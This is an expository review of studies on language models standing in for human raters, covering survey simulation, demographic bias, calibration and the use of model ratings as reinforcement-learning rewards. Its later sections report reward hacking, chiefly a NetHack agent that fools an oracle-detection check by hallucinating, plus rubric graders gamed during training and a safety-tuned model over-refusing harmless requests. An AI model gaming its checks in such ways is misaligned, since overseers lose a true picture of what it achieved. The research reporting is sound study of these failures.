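If a model is worth k raters and its errors are independent of theirs, its best weight in an average with n people is k/(n + k). A model worth two raters should get half the weight alongside two people, but only a fifth alongside eight. Published results fit this. In *ACORN* (2024), counting a model as one more rater helped when there were fewer than three human raters, but not when there were more. For concreteness ratings, Trott found that giving GPT-4 half the weight beat using human ratings alone only when there were fewer than six people.

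### Good averages, narrow spreads

In 2026, Ahn and colleagues analysed language models' predictions of human survey answers in four public datasets. In the dataset they studied most closely, GPT-4.1 had received detailed records of 1,728 people and predicted their answers to 133 questions. The model's average for each question had a correlation of 0.77 with the human average. The two differed by 8.6 points on a 0–100 scale, or about a third of a point on a 1–5 scale. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1 on the 1–5 scale, the model's average would be at most as accurate as the average of about eight raters.

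A bigger problem was that the model's answers varied too little. Their standard deviation on a typical question was 63% of the human figure, and in two of the other datasets it was 58% and 49%. In an American election survey it was 99%, but that result comes from GPT-3 and only four questions. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, also report too little variation and too many middling answers when models stand in for computer security staff, though they had only six real experts to compare with individually.

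A model whose ratings vary less than people's will underestimate how many people react strongly. Suppose people's ratings of an item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About 6.7% of people would then rate the item at least 1.5 points below its average. A model that got the average right but had a spread only 63% as wide would put that share at 0.9%. A company that used the model to estimate how many customers would hate a new design would get a figure that was far too low.

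*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a previously unpublished shopping experiment from 2010. In it, 52 Koreans in their twenties saw 12 special offers on instant noodles, with four types of promotion for each of three brands. For each offer, they answered whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. Ten models then answered the same questions on behalf of each person. As a baseline, the researchers pooled all the human answers and used that one distribution to predict the response to every offer.

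The models did best on brand choice. Qwen2.5-VL 72B predicted each brand's share to within 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the baseline, and its predicted shares correlated with the real ones at 0.96. However, each prompt included the person's own stated preferences, such as 50% for one brand and 30% for another, so the model already had much of the answer. No model beat the baseline at predicting whether people would buy at all. Four of the ten predicted a purchase every time, while the real purchase rate was about 95%.

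The results for the number of packs show how a prediction can match well in one way and poorly in another. The last column gives the average number of packs by which the predicted answers would have to change to match the real distribution.

| Prediction | Error in the average | Correlation across offers | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0 | 0.64 |
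| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 1.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| Human average for each offer, with no spread | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at telling which offers would sell more packs, and its distribution was the closest of any model's, but that distribution was still more than twice as far from the human answers as the baseline. Moon and colleagues conclude that judging models by their averages can be misleading. The last row supports this conclusion, since perfect averages with no spread gave a worse distribution than most of the models did. Similarly, Qwen3-VL 8B had the smallest error in the average of any model but only the fourth-closest distribution.

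For several models, though, most of the error was in the average itself. The distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their averages, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 the two figures are almost equal. The baseline, a single pooled distribution of human answers, is also hard to beat. It fits every offer quite well because, as the researchers acknowledge, the offers changed people's behaviour only slightly. A company that hasn't yet run a survey couldn't use this baseline, because it has no human answers to pool.

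Some of the narrowness comes from how researchers ask. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They asked the models for either one answer per simulated person or the probability of every option. They then compared the overall results with the real distributions, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

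| Survey | One answer per person | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| World Values Survey | 0.232–0.382 | 0.037–0.046 |

The last cell leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly gave unusable output. For the other models, asking for probabilities made the mismatch several times smaller. This agrees with Meister and colleagues' finding that models describe a distribution better than they simulate it. Asking for reasoning can make the match worse. In the noodle experiment, models that answered straight away came closer to the human distributions than models that reasoned first.

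### Why richer personas add little

A natural remedy is to tell the model more about each person. To test this, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's human average from both the real and the predicted answers, leaving only how far each person departs from the average. They then measured how much of the variation in the real departures the predictions explained. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10%. Adding demographic details raised this to 2.19%, and adding each person's full record from earlier surveys raised it to 4.44%. Other models given personas, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

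People's answers are partly random, so no model could reach 100%. To find the limit, Ahn and colleagues used a related dataset in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Around 61% of the variation in how people departed from the average was stable between the two rounds. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to the question, which helps explain why personas add so little, because a general description of someone doesn't reveal that they love jazz and dislike coriander.

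In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with a lookup table that gave the most common answer among people with the same demographics. The table was right 59% of the time on the American survey, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 28% of the time. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. The simple method had an advantage in both comparisons because it used other people's answers to the same questions. Still, the comparisons show that a high accuracy score is not evidence that a model's predictions reflect anything specific to the individual.

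That explains an apparent contradiction between two earlier studies of the same simulated people. One reported that the simulations were almost as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while the other found that they barely distinguished one person from another. According to Ahn and colleagues, the simulations scored 89% of people's own repeat accuracy on the first study's measure, but predicting the average answer for everyone would have scored 93%.

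Training a model on human answers can bring the spread of its predictions closer to the human spread while making its averages less accurate. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the correlation between its averages and the human averages fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and the typical error in its averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points.

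### When the average is enough

For many uses, none of this rules a model out. Someone who ranks ideas or estimates what people think overall doesn't need to know who disagrees. Ahn and colleagues also argue that a study estimating a population's average doesn't need to reconstruct every person in it. Of the 52 papers they reviewed that used simulated answers, 35 had checked only the averages. That is reasonable if the researchers needed only the averages.

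The warning about spread still matters when it affects the average. Suppose 60% of people rate an item 5 and the other 40% rate it 1. The average is 3.4, but the most common answer is 5. If a model gives the most common answer for every simulated person, the spread disappears and the average is also 1.6 points too high. If opinions were symmetrical around the most common answer, the average would be unaffected. Items with lopsided or divided opinions are therefore worth checking, and the overall correlation can be high even when the model gets them wrong.

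A narrow spread is therefore a reason to test a model's averages more carefully, but not a reason to reject them. If the averages are close to those of a human sample on the same kind of item, the model can be used to estimate human averages, whatever its spread. It shouldn't be used to estimate how many people would object to something unless its spread has been tested too.

### Have the models seen the answers?

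A model may do well on a published dataset because the human ratings were in its training data. It would then do worse on new items, which are the ones a researcher wants rated. Having seen the ratings is different from having read about the subject in general, which is what makes model ratings possible. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers rarely check for this problem. It cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models with people on new scenarios.

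The clearest evidence against memorisation as a full explanation comes from Trott. The ratings of how much a word resembles its meaning were published in 2023, but the training data for the GPT-4 version Trott used ended in September 2021. GPT-4's ratings on that task were still as good as the average of five to eight people's, a higher number than on two of the three older datasets. Earlier checks had also found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the older ratings. The noodle experiment also suggests that memorisation is not the full explanation, because its data were unpublished, but its best result depended partly on the preferences in the prompts.

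A fine-tuned model can do much worse on new material than on the material it was trained on. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on the results of 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.57% of the variation in people's departures from the average in those experiments, but 0.73% in 40 experiments kept out of its training. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.50% and 1.77% respectively. These figures concern individual answers, so they don't measure how much memorisation inflates scores for matching averages. A score on public data is best treated as an upper estimate until someone repeats the test on items written after the model's training data ended or on unpublished human ratings.

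## Whose average the ratings describe

An average rating exists only for a stated population. Suppose one group gives a joke an average of 2 and another gives it 4. If the population is half of each, its average is 3. If four-fifths of it belongs to the first group, the average is 2.4. In general,

μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …

where μ₁ is the first group's average and w₁ is its share of the population.

A prompt that asks how funny people would find the joke doesn't give the shares. Even naming a continent doesn't settle how to weight its countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They didn't weight countries by population, so that the largest wouldn't dominate, but a researcher who wanted every European to count equally would need to. When the prompt doesn't specify the population,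 the model's answer depends on its training text and on the people whose feedback tuned it.

### The early result

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. Its similarity score is 1 when two sets of answers have the same distribution, and is lower the further one set would have to move along the answer scale to match the other.

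Models trained only on internet text were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. Models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. For example, the untuned model ada scored 0.80 for liberals and 0.81 for very conservative people, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 and 0.66. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. The shift fits OpenAI's report that its paid raters were mostly young and college-educated, although OpenAI may have used different raters for its commercial models.

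Santurkar and colleagues measured the models' opinions from token probabilities, which Meister and colleagues later found to match human distributions poorly. The low overall scores are therefore partly due to this method. The differences between groups are better evidence, because the method was the same for every group.

### Countries and groups in newer models

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models to state the distribution of answers in words and compared the results with the World Values Survey in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.89 for Chile and 0.79 for both Egypt and Myanmar. On a 1–5 scale, its answers would have to move by about 0.4 points to match Americans' answers and about 0.9 points to match Egyptians'. China was among the model's six worst matches, even though DeepSeek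 is a Chinese company.

A model can score high on a country simply because that country is typical. The average of all countries' answers matched Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the model's score there doesn't show any particular knowledge of Chileans.

In Europe, Wightman and colleagues found that the answers of ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were closest to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sweden, the best-matched country, scored 0.09 higher than Bulgaria, the worst. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, the worst-matched group, while men and women differed by only 0.01. When the researchers reweighted respondents to give every country a similar mix of incomes, education, religion and other traits, the gaps between countries barely narrowed. Adjusting for those traits would therefore not make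 a model's answers fit Bulgaria.

A model can also score well by choosing the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score (0.745), tended to do this.

The surveys mostly asked for the model's own view rather than what people think. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking what people think by telling Gemma 4 31B to answer as a typical human. On a standard map of the world's cultural values, the model's answers fell among those of Catholic European countries.

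Ratings of individual texts are skewed in a similar way. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of 7,210 texts from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with those of 971 human annotators. When the prompt named no group, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best, and men and women equally well. Ratings from models tuned to follow instructions were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. This difference is small compared with the gap between countries, but it is in the same direction on all three tasks.

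In Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić's *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.2 was least accurate for people aged 50 and over. Its estimate of their average offensiveness rating was off by more than 24 percentage points with every prompt.

### Does naming the group help?

The wording of the prompt makes a large difference. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language. They measured how much closer each prompt moved the answers to those of the people it was meant to match, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

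| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best on three of the models and tied for best on Claude. It closed about a fifth of the original gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer to questions that people disagree on. The gains were largest on religion and smallest for countries such as Britain and the United States, where the English answers were already closer. Trust in institutions remained hard to predict. GPT-5.4 overestimated it in India and underestimated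 it in China.

The evidence conflicts on whether prompting in the local language helps. Liu and colleagues found that switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons, and that it helped even when the prompt already named the country or included examples of its people's answers. For China, the average score across models was 0.81 in English with no country named, 0.84 in Chinese, and 0.88 in Chinese with examples. Liu and colleagues asked for distributions, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for single answers, which may explain part of the disagreement. The effect also seems to depend on the model. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which tested advice on personal dilemmas, using the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Naming the country and asking for a prediction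 is the safer starting point, and the local language is worth testing.

Naming a demographic group in the prompt can make a model's ratings match that group's less closely. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-tuned models to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator would, the ratings moved about 0.3 points further from Black annotators' actual ratings. The next table shows why, in points on the 1–5 scale.

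| Group and task | Group's real difference from the overall mean | Change in the models' ratings after naming the group |
|---|---|---|
| White annotators, offensiveness | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

The models' ratings exaggerated one real difference between groups, showed another that didn't exist and reversed a third. Naming a group still often brought the politeness ratings closer to that group's, because the models initially rated the emails too low and almost any group label raised the ratings. An improvement after naming a group is therefore weak evidence that the model's ratings reflect how the group differs. These prompts had the models take on the group's perspective, so prompting them to predict the group's ratings might work better.

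An overall score can hide large errors for particular groups. When Mehrotra and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's offensiveness ratings, persona prompts gave the smallest average error on individual ratings, but the error in the average rating for people aged 50 and over reached 28 points.

Abels and colleagues turned individual people's survey answers about religion, authority and other values into short personas, had a model answer new questions as each person, and averaged the results. This usually predicted a country's average better than naming the country, and it helped most in countries such as Ghana that models otherwise match poorly. Detailed personas do little to predict how one person differs from the rest, as Ahn and colleagues found, but they can still move a country's average in the right direction. The method requires existing survey data from the country.

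### Calibrating to human answers

Supervised calibration uses known human answers to learn a correction. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression from the share of people a model predicted would choose each answer option to the share who actually chose it. They applied the regression to new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

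Across 15 models and three surveys, calibration improved the match in 95% of set-ups, by an average of about 16 points out of 100. One to ten example distributions were often enough. But most of the gain came from repairing poor readouts. The average score for the five main models rose only from 80 to 85 when the prompt named no group and the models stated the distribution in words.

Some of the gain from calibration may have little to do with the models. On the World Values Survey, nine set-ups that scored from 46.5 to 75.3 before calibration all scored exactly 80.3 afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the regression gave almost no weight to the model's output and predicted nearly the same shares every time. Anyone who calibrates ratings should check that the result beats a constant guess.

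Fitting one correction to everybody also raises scores for some groups and lowers them for others. For stated distributions, the average score rose from 73 to 84 for South America and from 81 to 89 for Western Africa, but fell from 86 to 83 for Australia and New Zealand. Kambhatla and colleagues suggest fitting each group separately, but they didn't test this. Their results for single groups come from four to six questions each, so a researcher who needs one group's ratings should test the model against ratings from that group.

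### When the mean describes nobody

Suppose half the population rates an item 1 and the other half rates it 5. The mean is 3, a rating that nobody gave. The choice of population also matters most for items that people disagree about this much. If the share who rate it 5 rises to 60%, the mean rises to 3.4, whereas if everyone rates an item 3, the mean is 3 in any population.

Separate averages of 1 and 5 describe a split well when it follows a boundary between groups, but often it doesn't. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment about men who pass laws on what women can do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both means are 2.5, so separate averages would hide how much more the women disagreed with each other than the men did. Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general.

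The right summary depends on the decision. Imagine that the same ten people rate two designs for a waiting room.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Six 4s and four 1s | Ten 3s |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| People who prefer it | 6 | 4 |
| People who rate it 1 | 4 | 0 |

B has the better mean rating. Choosing by the mean is defensible if the ratings measure something that adds up across people, such as comfort, and if one person's gain can make up for another's loss. It is also reasonable when people broadly agree and their ratings differ mainly through carelessness, or when the mean is used only to choose which items a person will look at next.

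If the ten people have agreed to decide by vote, the majority is the better guide, and A wins. If there are two waiting rooms, the owner needs a score for each group of users. If a rating of 1 means that someone can't use the room, the owner should look at the range or the share of 1s, whatever the mean is. An item split exactly in half has no majority, so it is best summarised by the share of people on each side.

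### Are the human ratings settled?

All of this assumes that people have opinions for a model to match. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect an opinion. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later research found that people also form preferences on the spot, for instance choosing differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". People can also read a word such as "helpful" in different ways. If a rating comes from the wording or the mood of the moment, a model that reproduces it has learned little about what people value.

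One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another scored two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 for harm. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 17% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, though 71% were within 15 points of each other.

An average can be stable even when individual answers are not, because random variation largely cancels across many people. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference worth using, but they argue that the variation isn't random. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

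Three things weaken that answer. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce some of the link between consistency and severity. Removing annotators also changes the population, so a different result doesn't show that the original one was wrong about the original annotators. Finally, most of the differences between people persisted in the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues used, so the instability was limited.

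The argument limits what agreement proves, but agreement is still useful. A model can predict well or badly how a population would answer a particular question, even if many of the answers are improvised. A shop that wants to forecast its customer ratings only needs that prediction to be good. Someone who wants to know what people would stand by after some thought first needs evidence about the human ratings. They can get it by asking some of the same people again weeks later, in different words, and checking whether the average changes.

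## Ratings as rewards for training agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. It then learns to take the actions that led to high rewards more often. A language model's ratings can supply the reward in two ways.

In direct scoring, the language model rates each episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Alternatively, researchers can collect the language model's preferences between pairs of items once and train a smaller program, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores everything the agent does. This is much faster, which matters in a game that an agent can play at 20,000 frames a second. But the reward model adds errors, and it becomes less accurate as the agent does things the original pairs didn't cover.

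### Rewards from one user's description

Kwon and colleagues used direct scoring. For each outcome, GPT-3 received a prompt with four parts:

1. a description of the task
2. the user's objective, as a few examples or a short phrase
3. the outcome of the episode, in words
4. a question asking whether the outcome meets the objective

Two hand-written programs, called parsers, connected GPT-3 to the agent. One turned the episode into text, and the other turned GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

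In the Ultimatum Game, the agent learned which offers to refuse. In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose an action, and the two choices determine both payoffs. The prompt for these games named a well-known goal, such as equal payoffs, and gave no examples. In the negotiation task, the agent and a partner divided books, hats and balls, with the agent negotiating in a style such as "stubborn" or "versatile". The prompt for this task included three example negotiations. The researchers checked the results against an exact definition of each objective.

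| Task | GPT-3's labels | Agent with GPT-3's rewards | Agent with baseline rewards | Agent with exact rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The figures show how often the labels or the agents were correct. In the matrix games, the baseline was GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt. In the other two tasks, it was a small model trained on the same examples. GPT-3's rewards beat the baseline by 23, 34 and 47 points, which the paper reports as an average gain of 35%. Agents did better than the labels in the matrix games because an agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, while GPT-3 has to identify all of them when labeling.

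In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 stayed accurate with a single example if the example included a short explanation. Without the explanation, its labelling accuracy fell by an average of 31.67% and the agents' accuracy by 28.8%. GPT-3's advantage over the small model was that it needed fewer examples. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the small model did about as well, but in the negotiation task it needed hundreds more than GPT-3 did.

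In a pilot study, ten users each chose a negotiating style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", and explained whether three sample negotiations showed it. The researchers trained one agent using those answers and another using the same answers with yes and no swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, the users rated the first agent 3.72 for how well it matched their style and the second 1.56. An agent trained to do the opposite is easy to outscore, so this result shows that the rewards moved the first agent towards the chosen style, but not how close they came to the best possible rewards.

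The target was always one user's objective. The results show that a model can apply a description of what somebody wants, which is a different skill from estimating what people want on average.

### Ratings that don't add up

*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) came closer to using average ratings. GPT-3.5, in the role of "a socially and morally aware person", rated events from −10 to 10. An agent received these ratings as rewards while it fetched a key and walked to a door. Fifteen people rated the same five events. The model's ratings equalled the human means or fell within the spread of human answers, except for eating in public, where some people pictured a restaurant and others public transport. When a vase stood on the shortest path, an ordinary agent broke it 215 times in 300 test episodes, while the agent rewarded with GPT-3.5's ratings never broke it.

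In a second test, GPT-3.5 rated breaking a vase −3 and killing a person −10. The agent could reach the door by breaking ten vases, for a total of −30, or by killing one person, for −10, so killing earned the higher reward. Each rating looks sensible alone, but an agent adds its rewards together, and on a scale that stops at −10, one death can't count as worse than ten broken vases rated −3 each.

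Wang fixed this by also asking GPT-3.5 to compare whole routes. GPT-3.5 preferred the route that broke the vases, and the agent received a small bonus for the actions on that route. The agent had stopped killing the person after 300 test episodes. The 15 people had rated only the events, so their ratings could not be used to check the agent's behaviour. Still, the test shows that ratings can match human averages on each item and be a bad reward when added up.

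### Learning NetHack from its messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of screens. The researchers gave Llama 2 70B 500,000 pairs of these messages and asked it to say which, if either, showed more progress. Llama 2 wasn't given the map and didn't choose any actions.

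The reward model learned a score r for each message, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gap between two scores into P, the probability that Llama 2 would prefer one message to the other. Training made the following loss as small as possible on average:

- −ln P(a preferred to b) if Llama 2 chose a
- −ln P(b preferred to a) if it chose b
- the mean of those two values if it chose neither

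Suppose a scores 1 higher than b, so P(a preferred to b) is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if Llama 2 chose a and 1.31 if it chose b. If Llama 2 chose neither, the loss is 0.81 but would be 0.69 if the scores were equal, so a "neither" answer pulls the two scores together.

The scores needed two corrections before they could serve as rewards. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so if they all happened to be high, the agent would earn a large reward for seeing any message at all. The researchers centred the scores on their mean and set all those below the median to zero. This threshold removed noise, but it also meant that the agent lost nothing when something bad happened. They then divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the episode:

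reward = r / N³ if r is at or above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the full reward, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Without this reduction for repeats, the method failed because the agent kept trying to use weapons and armour, which its version of the game didn't allow.

With both corrections, an agent trained only on the model's preferences got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards worked better still. The usual prompt included one sentence of hints to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Without the hints, the agent's score was clearly lower but it still played well, so Llama 2's preferences were already a useful guide to progress in NetHack.

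The approach probably succeeded partly because Llama 2 favoured events that tend to lead to progress, such as opening a door or finding a hidden passage. The agent was therefore rewarded for useful steps long before they earned it any points.

The preferences also discouraged some behaviour that most players would dislike. Killing the pet that accompanies the player earns points, and the agent trained on the score killed it 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences. However, when a prompt told Llama 2 to prefer combat, the resulting reward favoured attacking the pet. Klissarov and colleagues assessed the agents using game statistics and by inspecting their behaviour, and didn't ask players to rate them.

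### The hallucinated oracle

In the hardest task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The game gave a reward of 50 for finding the oracle and nothing for getting close. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent that received both the game's reward and the one based on Llama 2's preferences succeeded about 30% of the time.

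When the researchers looked at how the agent succeeded, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game, so the agent then approached a monster and did not attack, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The program that checked for success tested only whether something that looked like the oracle was nearby, so it marked the task complete.

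This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The loophole was in the hand-written success check, but an agent trained on that check alone never found it. With the preferences added, the agent learned to survive and fight well enough to reach the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone led to cheating when combined.

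The researchers then reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. They called the items "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show improvement towards the goal, and told Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. With the new reward, the agent went down through the dungeon and found the real oracle. The rewording made no significant difference on the ordinary score task.

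Rewording the prompt is a poor safeguard, because nobody could have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead to the cheat. Repairing the check is more dependable. When the researchers counted success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, the original prompt still produced an agent that sometimes found the oracle, though less than 30% of the time. People discovered the cheat only by looking at what the agent was doing, because it couldn't be detected from the success rate alone.

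### AI labels against human labels

The most direct comparison of human and model preferences as rewards is still *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback versus from human feedback). The researchers trained one copy of a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, with a reward model based on human preferences and another with a reward model based on the preferences of the much larger PaLM 2 L. People then judged the results, with three raters for each set of responses.

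| What people judged | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answer better than the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answer is harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. With either kind of label, much of the improvement in summaries came from making them longer. Both models also added stray full stops and spaces to the ends of summaries, possibly another case of reward hacking. The researchers removed these before raters saw the summaries.

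A reward model's agreement with human labels was an imperfect guide to its usefulness. On summaries, the reward model based on AI labels picked the response that people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one based on human labels, yet the two produced equally good summarisers. Another reward model, based on AI labels from a simpler prompt, scored 77.9% but produced a worse summariser than the one that scored 74.2%. The safest way to test a reward model is therefore to train an agent with it and have people judge the agent's outputs.

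The same paper compared the two ways of using ratings, with PaLM 2 XS as the rater in both. For direct scoring, the model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted mean rating, rescaled. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when training used a reward model. When the two methods' summaries were compared directly, people preferred those from direct scoring 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Skipping the reward model therefore seems worthwhile when there is enough compute to query the rater throughout training. On the task of writing helpful answers, the rater and the model being trained started as identical copies, and people still preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

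These results come from 2023 models. Model labels also did better at most budgets in Banerjee and colleagues' 2026 comparison, although a language model did most of the judging.

Other work tries to make AI labels easier to audit. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B answer simple questions about each request and response, such as whether the request asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight written rules turned the answers into a verdict on each response, and the verdicts determined which response was preferred. Anyone can trace a label back to the answers that produced it, although those answers may be wrong.

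Human raters annotated 200 of the requests, and Llama 3.3 gave usable output for 192. The eight it failed on were all harmful requests about self-harm. After training on 465 labelled pairs, a model refused 85% of toxic requests, but also 41% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. A program counted these refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases, so people didn't check the trained model's behaviour.

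### Rewards from a checklist

Since 2025, many researchers have replaced a single overall rating with a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, the criteria might include using the right formula, recommending a safe dose and explaining why a full correction would be dangerous. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

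reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets two essential criteria but misses one important and one optional criterion earns 2 of 3 possible points, or 0.67. They got better results overall by showing the grading model the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10 than by adding the weights.

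Qwen2.5 7B scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench when its training rewards came from the best rubric method rather than from an overall rating without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

| What the grading model received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 23.9% |
| Answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Answer and a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
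| Answer and a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Answer and a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and using both helped most. Model-written rubrics did as well as human-written ones only when the model could see a reference answer.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards during training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so that evaluation is clearly circular. No people rated the trained model's answers. On a multiple-choice science test, scored with an answer key, the gain was only 7%. That gain is better evidence of a real improvement, though the two tests also measure different abilities.

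*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the larger gains. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and had three stronger models check the criteria it marked as newly met. During training on medical tasks, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

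Even training with the better grader didn't guarantee better answers. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

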